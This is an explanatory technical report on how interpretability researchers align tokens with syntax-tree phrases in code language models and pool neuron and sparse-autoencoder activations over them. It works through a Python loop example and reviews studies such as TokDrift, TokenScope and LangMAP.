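# Phrase-level and token-level analysis of activations in code language models

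## What are tokens, phrases and activations in a code model?

A code language model is a neural network trained to predict program text, usually one token (a small piece of text) at a time. At every layer, the network computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks work inside, examine activations to learn what information about the code the model represents. Programmers think in larger units, such as variable names, function calls and loops. Token-level analysis examines activations one token at a time, while phrase-level analysis examines them for a phrase, a unit made of several tokens. The two methods can lead to different accounts of the same part of the network, and it is often hard to tell whether a unit reflects something in the model or only how the analyst divided the code.

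One line of Python will serve as the example throughout:

```python
for item in cart_items:
```

A complete loop also needs an indented body. Let it be `total += item.price`.

### Tokens, grammar tokens and the syntax tree

Before a model processes code, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) describes the usual way of building this vocabulary. It starts from characters or bytes and learns from a large corpus which fragments to merge into longer ones, based on how often they occur and not on grammar. Many tokenizers first split the text at whitespace so that no token crosses a word boundary.

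Python has its own tokenizer, which follows the language's grammar. The *Lexical analysis* chapter of the Python documentation lists the main categories of token as identifiers, keywords, literals, operators and delimiters. The spaces between them do not count as tokens. The tokenizer is also deterministic. Li and colleagues point out that `x+1` always gives an identifier, an operator and a literal, however the programmer spaces it.

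The table below compares the two. The split into model tokens is assumed for illustration, and ␣ marks a space that belongs to the token.

| Position | Model token (assumed) | Grammar token | Place in the syntax tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `for` | keyword `for` | start of the `For` node |
| 2 | `␣item` | identifier `item` | `Name` node, the loop's target |
| 3 | `␣in` | keyword `in` | no node of its own |
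| 4 | `␣cart` | identifier `cart_items`, first part | `Name` node, the thing to loop over |
| 5 | `_items` | identifier `cart_items`, second part | the same `Name` node |
| 6 | `:` | delimiter `:` | no node of its own |

A real model may split the line elsewhere. Li and colleagues found that even models from one family, such as Llama 3 and Llama 4, often share less than half of their vocabulary. The split can also change with what surrounds the line. In OpenCoder-1.5B, a small open code model, `for` at the left margin and `for` after an indent are two different vocabulary entries. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.056 between the vectors that the model stores for them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A random pair of entries would be about as similar. The same Python keyword therefore enters the model as two nearly unrelated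 inputs, and any similarity between them as loops has to come from later processing.

After Python's tokenizer comes the parser, which builds the syntax tree. Following the format on the Python documentation's *ast* page, the tree for the example is:

```
For(
    target=Name(id='item', ctx=Store()),
    iter=Name(id='cart_items', ctx=Load()),
    body=[...],
    orelse=[])
```

The `target` is the variable that the loop assigns to, `iter` is what it runs over, `body` holds the statements to repeat, and `orelse` holds an optional block that runs when the loop finishes normally. Nodes for expressions and statements also record where their text begins and ends. For `cart_items`, the offsets are 12 and 22, counting from zero. A program can use these offsets to find a node's text and then the matching model tokens, though this is harder where node and token boundaries disagree.

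In this tree, the `For` node covers the whole loop, including the body, so the line `for item in cart_items:` has no node of its own. Studying loop headers as a unit therefore requires a separate rule for where a header ends. The parser also doesn't create a `For` node for every `for` keyword. In `[item for item in cart_items]`, it creates a `comprehension` node instead.

In this report, a phrase is any contiguous run of tokens that a stated rule treats as one unit. The two tokens of `cart_items` are a phrase under the rule "one identifier", and all six tokens of the line are a phrase under the rule "one line".

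### Vectors, neurons and features

Nearly all current code language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, keeping one vector per position the whole way up. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block (also called the MLP), which works on each position separately. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, write the feed-forward block as

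h = act(x W₁) W₂

where x is the vector that reaches the block at one position, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and act is a nonlinear function. The product x W₁ is typically four times as long as x. A neuron, on their definition, is one coordinate of that longer intermediate vector, and its activation is the value of the coordinate. For the six tokens of the example, one neuron therefore gives six activations.

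Studies differ in what they call a "neuron". In the OpenCoder work, Wilam uses the word for an intermediate unit, as Feldhus and Kopf do, and counts 6,144 in each of 24 layers, or 147,456 in all. In *CSP-Atlas*, an earlier study of a different model, Wilam (2026) uses it for one of the 2,048 coordinates of the block's output, after W₂ has mixed the intermediate units together.

Studies define an "active" neuron differently. Feldhus and Kopf call a neuron active when its value is positive. *CSP-Atlas* counts a neuron as active when its absolute value exceeds a threshold, and uses thresholds of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.5. The OpenCoder study sets no threshold and reports each neuron's response in units of how much that neuron varies on ordinary code.

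Many neurons have more than one meaning, which makes them harder to read. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits the description of a neuron into several narrower ones. In one case, the list includes words such as "calculate", the symbol `#`, the symbol `+` in certain code, and the beginnings of lines in program snippets. The standard explanation, which Feldhus and Kopf also give, is superposition: a model has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each one as a combination of several neurons, and every neuron takes part in several combinations.

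Suppose a model has two coordinates and needs to represent three things: "loop", "comment" and "addition". It can give them the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which lie 120 degrees apart. The first coordinate is non-zero for all three and the second is non-zero for two, so neither coordinate has a single meaning. Together, the coordinates still contain the information about which things are present, as long as few of the three occur at once.

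Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get it back out. An SAE is a second, smaller model trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes the activation vector x from one position and computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

where W and b are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each coordinate of z is a feature, and z has many more coordinates than x. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from z. In the basic version that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, training minimises

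‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises large and numerous feature values, and λ sets the balance between them.

In the toy case, let the rows of W be the three directions and let b be zero. If only "comment" is present, Wx is (−½, 1, −½), and ReLU turns that into (0, 1, 0), which is the right answer. With "loop" and "comment" together the result is (½, ½, 0): the right two features, at half strength. With all three, the directions cancel and nothing comes through at all. Hence the interest in sparsity. He and colleagues, for instance, trained SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features on the Qwen3 models and aimed for 80 or 160 active ones at a time. (They trained on educational web text, so their features are not evidence about code.)

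Features also have drawbacks. They belong to the SAE and depend on its training data and size. Feldhus and Kopf also point to results in which SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on activations. The encoder's most important property for studying phrases is that its input, x, comes from a single position. A standard SAE feature is therefore a token-level quantity, like a neuron's activation, although x may already contain information from many earlier tokens.

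### What each position has access to

How much context a position holds depends on the attention block. Models that generate code from left to right use causal attention, in which token t can draw only on tokens 1 to t. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ + M) V

Row i of QKᵀ holds scores for how relevant each position is to position i, dₖ is a scaling constant, and V holds the content available from each position. The softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1. The mask M adds −∞ to the score of every later position, which makes its weight exactly zero.

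Within a phrase such as a `for` loop, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the code before it. The activations at `for` are therefore the same whether the line continues with `item in cart_items:` or `line in report:`, and whatever the body does. At `␣cart`, the model has processed only part of the identifier, which is complete at `_items`. Activations at the colon can reflect the whole header but none of the body. Of the loop's tokens, only the last has activations that can reflect the entire loop.

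Wilam's two studies take activations from different tokens. The OpenCoder study uses the first token of the construct, so its results for loops concern what the model has computed on reaching the word `for`. The *CSP-Atlas* study uses the last token of the whole prompt, on the grounds that information from the full sequence can collect there. Some of its prompts have unrelated code after the construct, so their last token is outside the construct.

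The last token has access to the whole loop but may not retain all of it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that over-squashing, in which information from many positions has to fit into one fixed-size vector, affects the last token of a causal model most. Wilam acknowledges in *CSP-Atlas* that if the model spreads a construct over several positions, the last one may hold only part of it. A neuron's inactivity at the last token is therefore weak evidence that the model has no neuron for the construct.

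As *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) explains, encoder models of the BERT type commonly have no causal mask and use the context on both sides of a token. CodeBERT is an encoder of this type for code. Its vector at `for` can already contain information about the loop's body, so first-token readings from CodeBERT and OpenCoder measure different things about the same loop.

### Token-level and phrase-level questions

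Token-level analysis examines what is active at one position, while phrase-level analysis examines what is active across a unit of several tokens or because of that unit. A neuron can meet one of these last two conditions without meeting the other, as two invented examples show.

Suppose one neuron has the activations 0, 0, 0, 2.1, 2.6 and 0 on the six tokens of the example. We would describe it as a detector of `_items` if we looked for its strongest token, but we would say it responds to the name of the collection if we combined the values within each identifier, for instance by taking their mean or maximum. Both descriptions fit this one line of code.

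The other neuron is zero on every token of the header and active on the first token of the body. If we change the header to `if item in cart_items:` and keep the body the same, the neuron is no longer active, so its activation depended on the loop. Combining its values over the header can't reveal this dependence, because they are all zero. To find neurons like this, an analyst has to compare inputs with and without the unit and read activations at a position that may lie outside it.

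*Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025), which studies natural language rather than code, looks for a rhythm across positions that cannot be seen at any single token. It searches for MLP neurons whose activity peaks at the rate at which phrases recur in the input, or at the rate for sentences, which is half as fast. It reports "phrase neurons" and "sentence neurons" in all six models it covers.

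Some work on code combines token values over syntactic units without analyzing activations. The *TokenScope* tool (Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) groups tokens by expression, statement, line or block and aggregates the model's confidence and attention weights within each group. *Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures* (2023) similarly aggregates the probabilities of predicted tokens. A low confidence or probability score for an expression reflects the model's uncertainty when generating it, but doesn't show how any neuron activated.

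### Three things called grouping

Papers on code models also use "grouping" for operations that have little in common.

A contiguous phrase is a group of neighbouring tokens within one input. For example, `␣cart` and `_items` form a phrase because they are adjacent and spell one identifier. The analyst sets phrase boundaries using the grammar or another chosen rule before looking at any activations.

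Some analyses group whole programs that share a construct. For *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam generated 63,800 short prompts, each with a known construct and a known Python builtin such as `len` or `print`. A neuron counts towards the `for` loop only if, for each builtin that appears with the loop, it is active in a large enough share of the prompts. Averaging or intersecting over prompts in this way removes the effects of incidental naming and layout. Each prompt contributes activations from only one token position, so tokens within a prompt are not combined. "The neurons for the `for` loop" are therefore neurons that respond consistently at that position when the prompt contains a loop, and they need not be active throughout the loop's tokens.

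A cluster is a group of activation vectors that lie close together. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) extracted a vector at each layer for every token in 30,000 code snippets. They sorted the vectors into 350 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that keeps the spread within each cluster small. One cluster contained `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`. These tokens need not be adjacent or even occur in the same program. The model's vectors determine the boundary more than in the other two cases, though the researchers still chose the number of clusters and left out very frequent tokens such as `int` and `;`.

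A result about one kind of grouping does not automatically hold for another. If the vectors for `for` from a thousand programs form a tight cluster, that may be only because they are all the same token, and the cluster doesn't show whether any neuron stays active from the start of a loop to its end.

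## How is a phrase located in tokenised code?

To apply a rule such as "one function call", an analyst needs to know which model tokens belong to which node of the syntax tree. Neither the tokenizer nor the parser records this, so the analyst has to match tokens to nodes by comparing their positions in the source text.

### Matching character ranges

A small change to the running example brings out the difficulties. Suppose the loop goes through the items in sorted order:

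```python
for item in sorted(cart_items):
```

The first step is to parse the code and look up each node's character range. Positions are counted from zero, and the end of a range is the first position after it. The call `sorted(cart_items)` covers 12–30, and inside it the name `sorted` covers 12–18 and the name `cart_items` covers 19–29. The second step is to get the character range of every token. The token split below is again assumed for illustration.

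| Model token | Range | Grammar tokens it touches | Within the call (12–30)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `for` | 0–3 | `for` | no |
| `␣item` | 3–8 | `item` | no |
| `␣in` | 8–11 | `in` | no |
| `␣sorted` | 11–18 | `sorted` | all but the space |
| `(` | 18–19 | `(` | yes |
| `cart` | 19–23 | `cart_items` | yes |
| `_items` | 23–29 | `cart_items` | yes |
| `):` | 29–31 | `)` and `:` | only the parenthesis |

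The phrase and token ranges must use the same unit and starting point. Python's `ast` module counts bytes from the start of each line, while tokenizer libraries commonly count characters from the start of the text. An accented letter or a second line of code is enough to make the offsets differ.

The last step is to assign tokens to nodes. Suppose a node covers the range from a to b and a token covers the range from s to e. A strict rule assigns the token to the node if the whole token lies inside the node's range (a ≤ s and e ≤ b). A looser rule assigns it if the two ranges share at least one character (s < b and e > a).

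The strict rule assigns the call only `(`, `cart` and `_items`. It excludes `␣sorted`, which starts one character before the call, and `):`, which contains the closing parenthesis but ends one character after the call. The name `sorted` therefore gets no tokens. Trimming leading spaces from the token ranges fixes the problem for `␣sorted` but not for `):`. The looser rule assigns the call all five tokens from `␣sorted` to `):`, including a colon that isn't part of it. The model computes a single set of activations for `):`, so no rule can divide them between the parenthesis and the colon.

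Real tokenizers produce tokens that cross grammar boundaries. Li and colleagues give an example in which a single token contains `():` and the line break after it, so it closes a parameter list, ends a function header and ends a line. In another, `.factorial` is split into `.factor` and `ial`, so the first token combines a dot with part of a name. They take the shortest run of model tokens that covers the grammar tokens of interest, which for this call gives the same five tokens as the looser rule.

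### Tools that average over syntax nodes

Esmaeili's TokenScope also uses overlap. A syntax-tree unit is a candidate for a token if the two share any character, whether the token lies entirely within the unit or overlaps its start or end. When a token has several candidates, TokenScope assigns it to the one ranked highest in a fixed priority order, which puts identifiers above delimiters, for example. The token `.factor` would therefore go to the identifier. Ranking identifiers above delimiters doesn't determine where `):` goes, because both of its candidates are delimiters.

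The tool has five modes. One keeps every token separate, and the others aggregate by expression, statement, line or block. An expression can be as small as a literal, while a block can be a whole function body. All of this depends on parsing the code, which can fail when the model has generated only part of a program.

*Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures* introduced ASTxplainer, an earlier method of this kind, in 2023. Its alignment function finds the tokens within each node's range, and its aggregation function combines the model's next-token probabilities for those tokens into one value for the node. In the paper's worked example, the five parts of the parameter list `(string, character)` have the values 0.07, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and the whole list gets their mean, 0.23. The study itself used the median, which would be 0.1 here. Averaging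 over tokens instead of parts would also change the result, because `string` and `character` take two tokens each and would count double.

The study applied the method to 12 models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, using 50,000 Python snippets. Overall scores ranged from 0.48 for a model trained mostly on natural language to 0.84 for one with further training on Python.

Bodla and Yang (2025), in *PROTOCODE*, describe a 2024 method called ASTrust, by Palacio and colleagues, that likewise passes token probabilities up the syntax tree. They object that it needs too much memory when the model samples its output, because it has to store probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every step. Their own method, ProtoCode, keeps the averaging over nodes but replaces the probabilities with attribution scores. These are supposed to measure how much the example programs in the prompt influenced each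 generated token. ProtoCode combines the vectors of the examples into one vector zₐ, takes the vector z_w of each generated token, and computes

score(w) = d(zₐ · z_w) / dz_w

It then normalises the scores and averages them, first over the tokens of each node and then over eight categories such as iteration and exception handling.

As printed, the formula would give every token in a program the same score, because the derivative of zₐ · z_w with respect to z_w is zₐ, which is the same for every token. The differences that Bodla and Yang report between categories presumably come from a step missing from the equation. A low attribution score would mean only that the examples had little influence on that part of the code, but they also read low scores for exception handling as a sign that models are bad at it.

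All of these tools average probabilities, attribution scores or similar measures, not neuron activations. Their alignment rules would work equally well for activations, because the rules use only character ranges. But a left-to-right model computes the probability of `cart` at the previous position, when it has read only as far as `(`, while the activations at `cart` are computed after it has read `cart`. Averaging probabilities over a call therefore summarises what the model computed one position before each token in the call.

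### How closely tokens match the grammar

The number of awkward tokens depends on the tokenizer and the programming language. *LangMAP* (Meister, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) measures how well tokens match the syntax tree by the fraction of leaves whose start and end both fall on a token boundary. Leaves are the tree's smallest nodes, such as a single name or parenthesis.

For the example line, the leaves are the eight grammar tokens. `cart_items` spans two tokens but passes because both its ends are token boundaries. The closing parenthesis and the colon fail. If we ignore leading spaces, the other six leaves pass. If we count a leading space as part of its token, `item`, `in` and `sorted` also fail, and only three pass. This kind of score is hard to interpret without knowing how it treats spaces.

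LangMAP is a method for improving the match while keeping the tokenizer's vocabulary fixed. A piece of text can usually be split into vocabulary entries in many ways. LangMAP estimates how common each entry v is in each programming language, written φ(v), and looks for the split v₁, …, vₘ with the largest product

φ(v₁) · φ(v₂) · … · φ(vₘ)

It repeats the search with each language's estimates and keeps the most probable split overall, so nobody has to specify the text's language.

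Meister and colleagues compared this with the original splits for eight tokenizers and nine programming languages, using 100 source files per language. The match improved in all 72 combinations, by 0.3 to 6.6 percentage points, with an average of 2.7. Delimiters gained 3.0 points and identifiers 2.8, while keywords gained only 0.3. The share of identifiers split into several tokens fell by 0.9 points.

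Because the vocabulary stayed the same, at least some of the mismatch comes from how tokenizers choose between available entries. A tokenizer may join `):` even though it has separate entries for `)` and `:`. It's unclear how much mismatch remains, since the published tables give only differences between the two methods. Some of the gain may come from the new splitting algorithm rather than the language-specific estimates. XGLM's tokenizer, the only one of the eight that already used this type of algorithm, gained the least, at 0.9 points.

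Meister and colleagues point out that feeding the improved splits to an existing model without further training makes it systematically worse, because it learned from the original splits. The activations would then come from a model processing unfamiliar input, so retokenisation is more useful as a deliberate test than as a routine way to get cleaner phrases. There is also no evidence yet that a better match helps a code model after retraining. The study did no fine-tuning on code, and in its natural-language experiments only one of nine accuracy differences was statistically distinguishable from zero.

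### Does the mismatch affect what models do?

TokDrift, a framework by Li and colleagues, changes how a program splits into tokens without changing what the program does, then checks whether the model's answer is still correct.

It has 24 rewrite rules. Six change the style of names, for example from `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst`. The other eighteen insert a space that the grammar ignores, for example changing `):` to `) :`. Sixteen of these target specific pairs of neighbouring grammar tokens. The other two are catch-all rules, and the broader one adds a space after every operator directly followed by an identifier or another operator.

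Li and colleagues applied one rule at a time and tested nine instruction-tuned models: small, medium and large versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. The tasks were fixing bugs, summarising code, and translating between Java and Python. They used automatic tests to check whether each answer was correct. To test a summary, they had the model write code from its own summary and ran the tests on that code.

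Their main measure is sensitivity:

sensitivity = inputs where correctness flips / inputs that the rule changes

A flip can go from correct to incorrect or from incorrect to correct. Average sensitivity was 9.26% for the naming rules and 8.29% for the spacing rules. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the most accurate of the models, flipped on 6.09% of the changed inputs. Models probably changed their output more often than this, since an answer can change and still be correct or still be wrong.

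Overall accuracy changed much less because many flips cancelled out. Averaged over the nine models, the effect of a rule ranged from −2.90 to +0.32 percentage points. Separating `):` lowered accuracy by 0.02 points on average, with effects on individual models ranging from −1.03 to +1.29. The largest drop was 8.27 points, for the 8B Llama model on Java inputs under the broader catch-all rule. In one translation task, adding a space to `.factorial` produced the tokens `.` and `␣factorial`, which follow the grammar, and the answer changed from wrong to correct.

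It is harder to say how much of this is due to tokens, because the rewrites also make code look unusual. Li and colleagues counted about 144 million uses of `()` in Java code on GitHub and about 195,000 of `( )`, so a model might do worse on `( )` simply because it has rarely seen it. The study also has no control edit, such as an extra blank line, to show how often answers flip when the code's own tokens stay the same.

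One comparison in the study comes closer to isolating the effect of tokens. For the large model in each family, Li and colleagues separated inputs in which a rewrite changed how some identifier was divided from inputs in which it didn't. Under the naming rules, DeepSeek-Coder-33B had a sensitivity of 10.82% in the first group and 6.61% in the second. The other two large models showed the same pattern, as did all three under the spacing rules. This suggests that how an identifier is divided matters, although the first group may also contain longer programs with more rewritten places.

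To find out where in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B the effect begins, Li and colleagues looked at its hidden states, the vectors at each position after a given layer. For the last token of each changed sequence, they computed the cosine similarity between its hidden states before and after the rewrite. The similarity was almost zero at the input layer, rose and usually levelled off in the middle layers, and fell again at the output. For two of the spacing rules, which rewrite `()` as `( )` and `).` as `) .`, it stayed low in the middle layers too.

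The study concludes that the problem originates in the early embeddings, where tokens don't follow grammatical boundaries. Its measurements don't fully support this conclusion. Different vocabulary entries often have nearly unrelated input vectors, as the two `for` entries in OpenCoder do, so we should expect a similarity near zero at the input whether or not it affects the answer. Showing that the early difference causes the flips would require an intervention, such as copying the original hidden states into the run on the rewritten code. The study doesn't include such an experiment, and its layer analysis covers only one model. The later rise in similarity does fit with evidence that models merge the pieces of a word in their early layers.

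These results mean that formatting can confound phrase-level analysis. The same call can have a different number of tokens, and a different last token, depending on where the programmer put spaces. If one construct in a dataset tends to come from tightly spaced code and another from loosely spaced code, a neuron that responds to spacing can look like one that distinguishes the constructs.

### Choices that remain after alignment

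Even after matching every token to the tree, the analyst has to decide which nodes to compare and what to count as part of each one.

Nodes overlap because they are nested. The token `cart` belongs to the name `cart_items`, to the call, to the loop and to any function around the loop. ASTxplainer's alignment counts it in all of them, so one strong activation at `cart` would affect all four averages, which are therefore not independent evidence. Assigning each token to a single node avoids this, but it can split phrases. If names had priority over calls, the call in the example would keep only `(` and `):`. Working at one level at a time, as TokenScope's modes do, helps, but calls still overlap when one contains another, as in `sorted(set(cart_items))`. The analyst then needs a further rule, such as always using the outermost call.

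Phrases also vary enormously in length. The name `item` takes one token, while a loop with a long body may take hundreds. Suppose a neuron is active at 2% of tokens, at random and regardless of what the code means. The chance that it is active at least once in a phrase of n tokens is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

That is about 10% for the five tokens of the call and about 87% for a loop of 100 tokens. If we count a neuron as responding to a phrase whenever it is active anywhere inside it, this neuron will seem selective for loops over calls. Any comparison between constructs therefore has to account for length.

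Whether punctuation belongs to a phrase depends partly on the parser. Python's `ast` module creates no nodes for parentheses or colons, whereas Tree-sitter, the parser library behind both TokenScope and ASTxplainer, includes them as leaves. The indentation before a loop's body lies within the range of the `For` node but outside every statement in the body, so it is included when we group tokens by loop but not when we group them by statement.

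These choices matter most at the end of a phrase. In a left-to-right model, the activations at `_items` can't reflect whether the call is complete, because `, reverse=True` could follow. The next token, `):`, is the first position where the model has read the whole call, but it also contains the colon that ends the loop header. Leaving out `):` removes the only token in the phrase that could represent the complete call, but if we include it, a neuron that responds to the ends of headers may look like one that responds to calls. Calls that end in a separate `)` token avoid this problem, so we can check whether a result also holds for them.

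## How are activations combined over a phrase?

To compare phrases or neurons, analysts usually reduce a neuron's activations over a phrase to a single number, a step called pooling. The choice among common pooling rules can change which neuron appears to respond most to the same piece of code.

### Six rules applied to one line

Let a₁, …, aₙ be a neuron's activations at the n tokens of a phrase. The neuron counts as active at a token when its activation is above a threshold θ, which is often zero.

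| Rule | Formula | Gives a high value when the neuron is |
|---|---|---|
| First token | a₁ | active where the phrase begins |
| Last token | aₙ | active where the phrase ends |
| Mean | (a₁ + … + aₙ) / n | active through much of the phrase, or very active in a small part of it |
| Maximum | largest of a₁, …, aₙ | strongly active at any one token |
| Sum | a₁ + … + aₙ | active at many tokens, so long phrases tend to score higher |
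| Share active | (number of tokens with aₜ > θ) / n | active at most tokens, however weakly |

Here are invented activations for two neurons on the line `for item in cart_items:`.

| Neuron | `for` | `␣item` | `␣in` | `␣cart` | `_items` | `:` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

With θ = 0, the six rules give these results:

| Neuron | First | Last | Mean | Maximum | Sum | Share active |
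|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.9** | 0 | 0.7 | **3.3** | 4.2 | 33% |
| B | 0.5 | **1.0** | **0.8** | 1.0 | **4.8** | **100%** |

Neuron A ranks higher by the first token and the maximum, and neuron B ranks higher by the other four rules.

The two means are close even though the neurons behave very differently. When no activation is negative, the mean equals the share of active tokens times their average activation, which is ⅓ × 2.1 for A and 1 × 0.8 for B. Reporting the share next to the mean would show the difference.

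The ranking also depends on the phrase. If we pool over the identifier `cart_items` instead of the whole line, A's mean rises to 1.65 and B's only to 0.85, so A ranks higher. Which phrase scores higher for B depends on the pooling rule. B's sum is larger for the line (4.8 against 1.7), but its mean is slightly larger for the identifier (0.85 against 0.8).

Raw values are also hard to compare between neurons because their scales are arbitrary. In a feed-forward block with a ReLU, we could multiply all of B's activations by four and divide its outgoing weights by four without changing the model's output. B would then rank higher than A by the first token and the maximum too. Dividing each neuron's activations by how much they vary on ordinary code, as Wilam does for OpenCoder, removes this problem. The share of active tokens doesn't depend on scale when θ is zero.

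Negative activations are also a problem because they cancel positive ones in a mean or a sum and have no effect on the maximum, however large their magnitude. Taking absolute values first avoids both effects but treats a strongly negative activation like a strongly positive one.

A less common rule is a weighted mean that gives later tokens more weight, because in a left-to-right model they have more context. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to combine a code snippet's token vectors into one vector. In the usual version, token t of n has the weight t / (1 + 2 + … + n). This gives 0.83 for neuron A and 0.87 for neuron B.

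### Averaging before or after the ReLU

For sparse autoencoder features, the analyst also has to choose the order of operations. The analyst can compute the feature at every token and average the results, or average the token vectors first and run the encoder once, which takes less computation. The two methods generally give different values.

The encoder computes ReLU(Wx + b). Because Wx + b is linear up to a constant, averaging the vectors x has the same effect as averaging the inputs to the ReLU. Averaging the vectors therefore differs from averaging the encoder's outputs only in whether the averaging happens before or after the ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.

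Suppose a feature's inputs to the ReLU at four tokens are 3, −1, −1 and −1. Applying the ReLU first gives 3, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.75. Averaging first gives 0, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so the averaged vector doesn't show the feature even though it is active at one token.

Averaging after the ReLU always gives a result at least as large as averaging before it. Let P be the sum of the positive inputs divided by n, and let N be the sum of the absolute values of the negative inputs divided by n. Averaging after the ReLU gives P. Averaging before it gives P − N, or zero if N is larger than P. The gap is therefore the smaller of P and N, which is never negative. In the example, P and N are both 0.75, so the gap is 0.75. The gap is zero only if no two inputs have opposite signs.

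Averaging the inputs first is especially likely to lose sparse features, because they are inactive at most tokens. If a feature has an input of 3 at one token and −1 at all the others, averaging the inputs first gives an activation of 1 for a phrase of two tokens, ⅓ for three tokens and 0 for four or more. Averaging the activations instead gives 1.5, 1 and 0.75 for two, three and four tokens, and the value keeps shrinking as the phrase gets longer but never reaches zero.

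If the analyst reads a single token, there is nothing to combine, so it doesn't matter whether combining comes before or after encoding. The order also makes no difference for the maximum if the analyst takes it over the feature's values before the ReLU, because a larger input to the ReLU never gives a smaller output. But summing the vectors before encoding introduces an extra error, because the encoder adds the constant b once instead of n times.

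The inequality also depends on the ReLU. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) uses autoencoders with a JumpReLU, which leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. With this function, averaging first can give the larger value. If the threshold is 1 and the inputs are 0.9 and 1.3, applying the JumpReLU first gives 0 and 1.3, with a mean of 0.65. Averaging first gives 1.1, which exceeds the threshold.

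Some autoencoders use a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest feature values at each position and sets the rest to zero. This creates a second difference, because each feature's value depends on the other features' values at that position. In the following example, k is 1 and no input is negative, so a ReLU would change nothing.

| | Feature F | Feature G | Feature H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input at token 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
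| Input at token 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Keep the largest at each token, then average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Average, then keep the largest | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The two procedures produce no active features in common. H is not the largest at any token, but it has the highest average. The number of active features can also differ. With k = 80, encoding the averaged vector of a 20-token phrase gives at most 80 active features, while averaging the separately encoded tokens can give up to 1,600.

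An autoencoder trained on single-token vectors may handle an averaged vector poorly. Token vectors partly cancel when they point in different directions, so their average tends to be shorter than the vectors the autoencoder was trained on. Training the autoencoder on averaged vectors removes this mismatch but produces a different set of features.

### The effect of phrase length

The maximum activation over a phrase tends to be higher for longer phrases, even when the neuron has nothing to do with them, because it is above zero if the neuron is active at any token. The neuron in the earlier example, which is active at a random 2% of tokens, has about a 10% chance of being active at least once in a five-token phrase, 33% in a 20-token phrase and 87% in a 100-token phrase.

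Raising the threshold doesn't solve this. Suppose we count only very strong activations, which occur at 0.1% of tokens. The chance of finding one is about 0.5% for five tokens and 9.5% for 100 tokens. The ratio between these chances has grown from about 9 to about 19, because when activations are rare, the chance of finding one is almost proportional to the phrase's length.

A list of the phrases with the highest mean activations will tend to contain short phrases, while a list based on the maximum or the sum will tend to contain long ones. The mean's expected value doesn't depend on length, but it varies more for short phrases. If a neuron's activation is 1 on a random 2% of tokens and 0 on the rest, about 10% of five-token phrases will have a mean of at least 0.2 by chance, because they need only one active token. A 100-token phrase would need 20 active tokens to reach the same mean, but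 would have two on average.

It is possible to correct for length by converting the results back to a rate per token. If a neuron is active somewhere in a fraction q of the phrases of length n, the matching rate is

p = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/n)

This formula gives about 2% for both the 33% of 20-token phrases and the 10% of five-token phrases. But it assumes that tokens are independent, and neighbouring tokens in code often share activations. If the same neuron were active on about 2% of tokens but in runs of four, only about 11% of 20-token phrases would contain an activation. Comparing phrases with equally long stretches from random places in the same code is more reliable.

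### Which tokens studies of correctness read

Researchers often pick one pooling rule without testing others, but *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) compares the last token's hidden state with the average hidden state over all tokens of the response. It does not pool the activations of single neurons.

Their aim was to find a direction in the hidden states that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. In the version that worked best overall, they subtracted the average vector h̄₋ of the incorrect programs from the average vector h̄₊ of the correct ones:

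v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

They then scored a new program by how far its hidden state h lies along this direction:

score = (h · v) / ‖v‖

For each test problem, the method had to pick the one correct program out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two sets of Python problems. HumanEval has 164 self-contained problems, while the 1,140 problems in BigCodeBench require external libraries such as numpy. With a neutral prompt containing only the task and the code, the four models scored in these ranges:

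| Benchmark | Last token | Average over the response |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 65–75% | 50–64% |
| BigCodeBench | 48–54% | 71–77% |

The two rules ranked in opposite order on the two benchmarks. The score is linear in h, so scoring the average vector gives the same result as averaging the token scores. The order of these two steps therefore can't explain the reversal.

Ribeiro and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in accuracy each choice explained. The choice between last token and average explained 20% within BigCodeBench and 6% within HumanEval, but less than 1% across both benchmarks together, because its opposite effects cancelled out.

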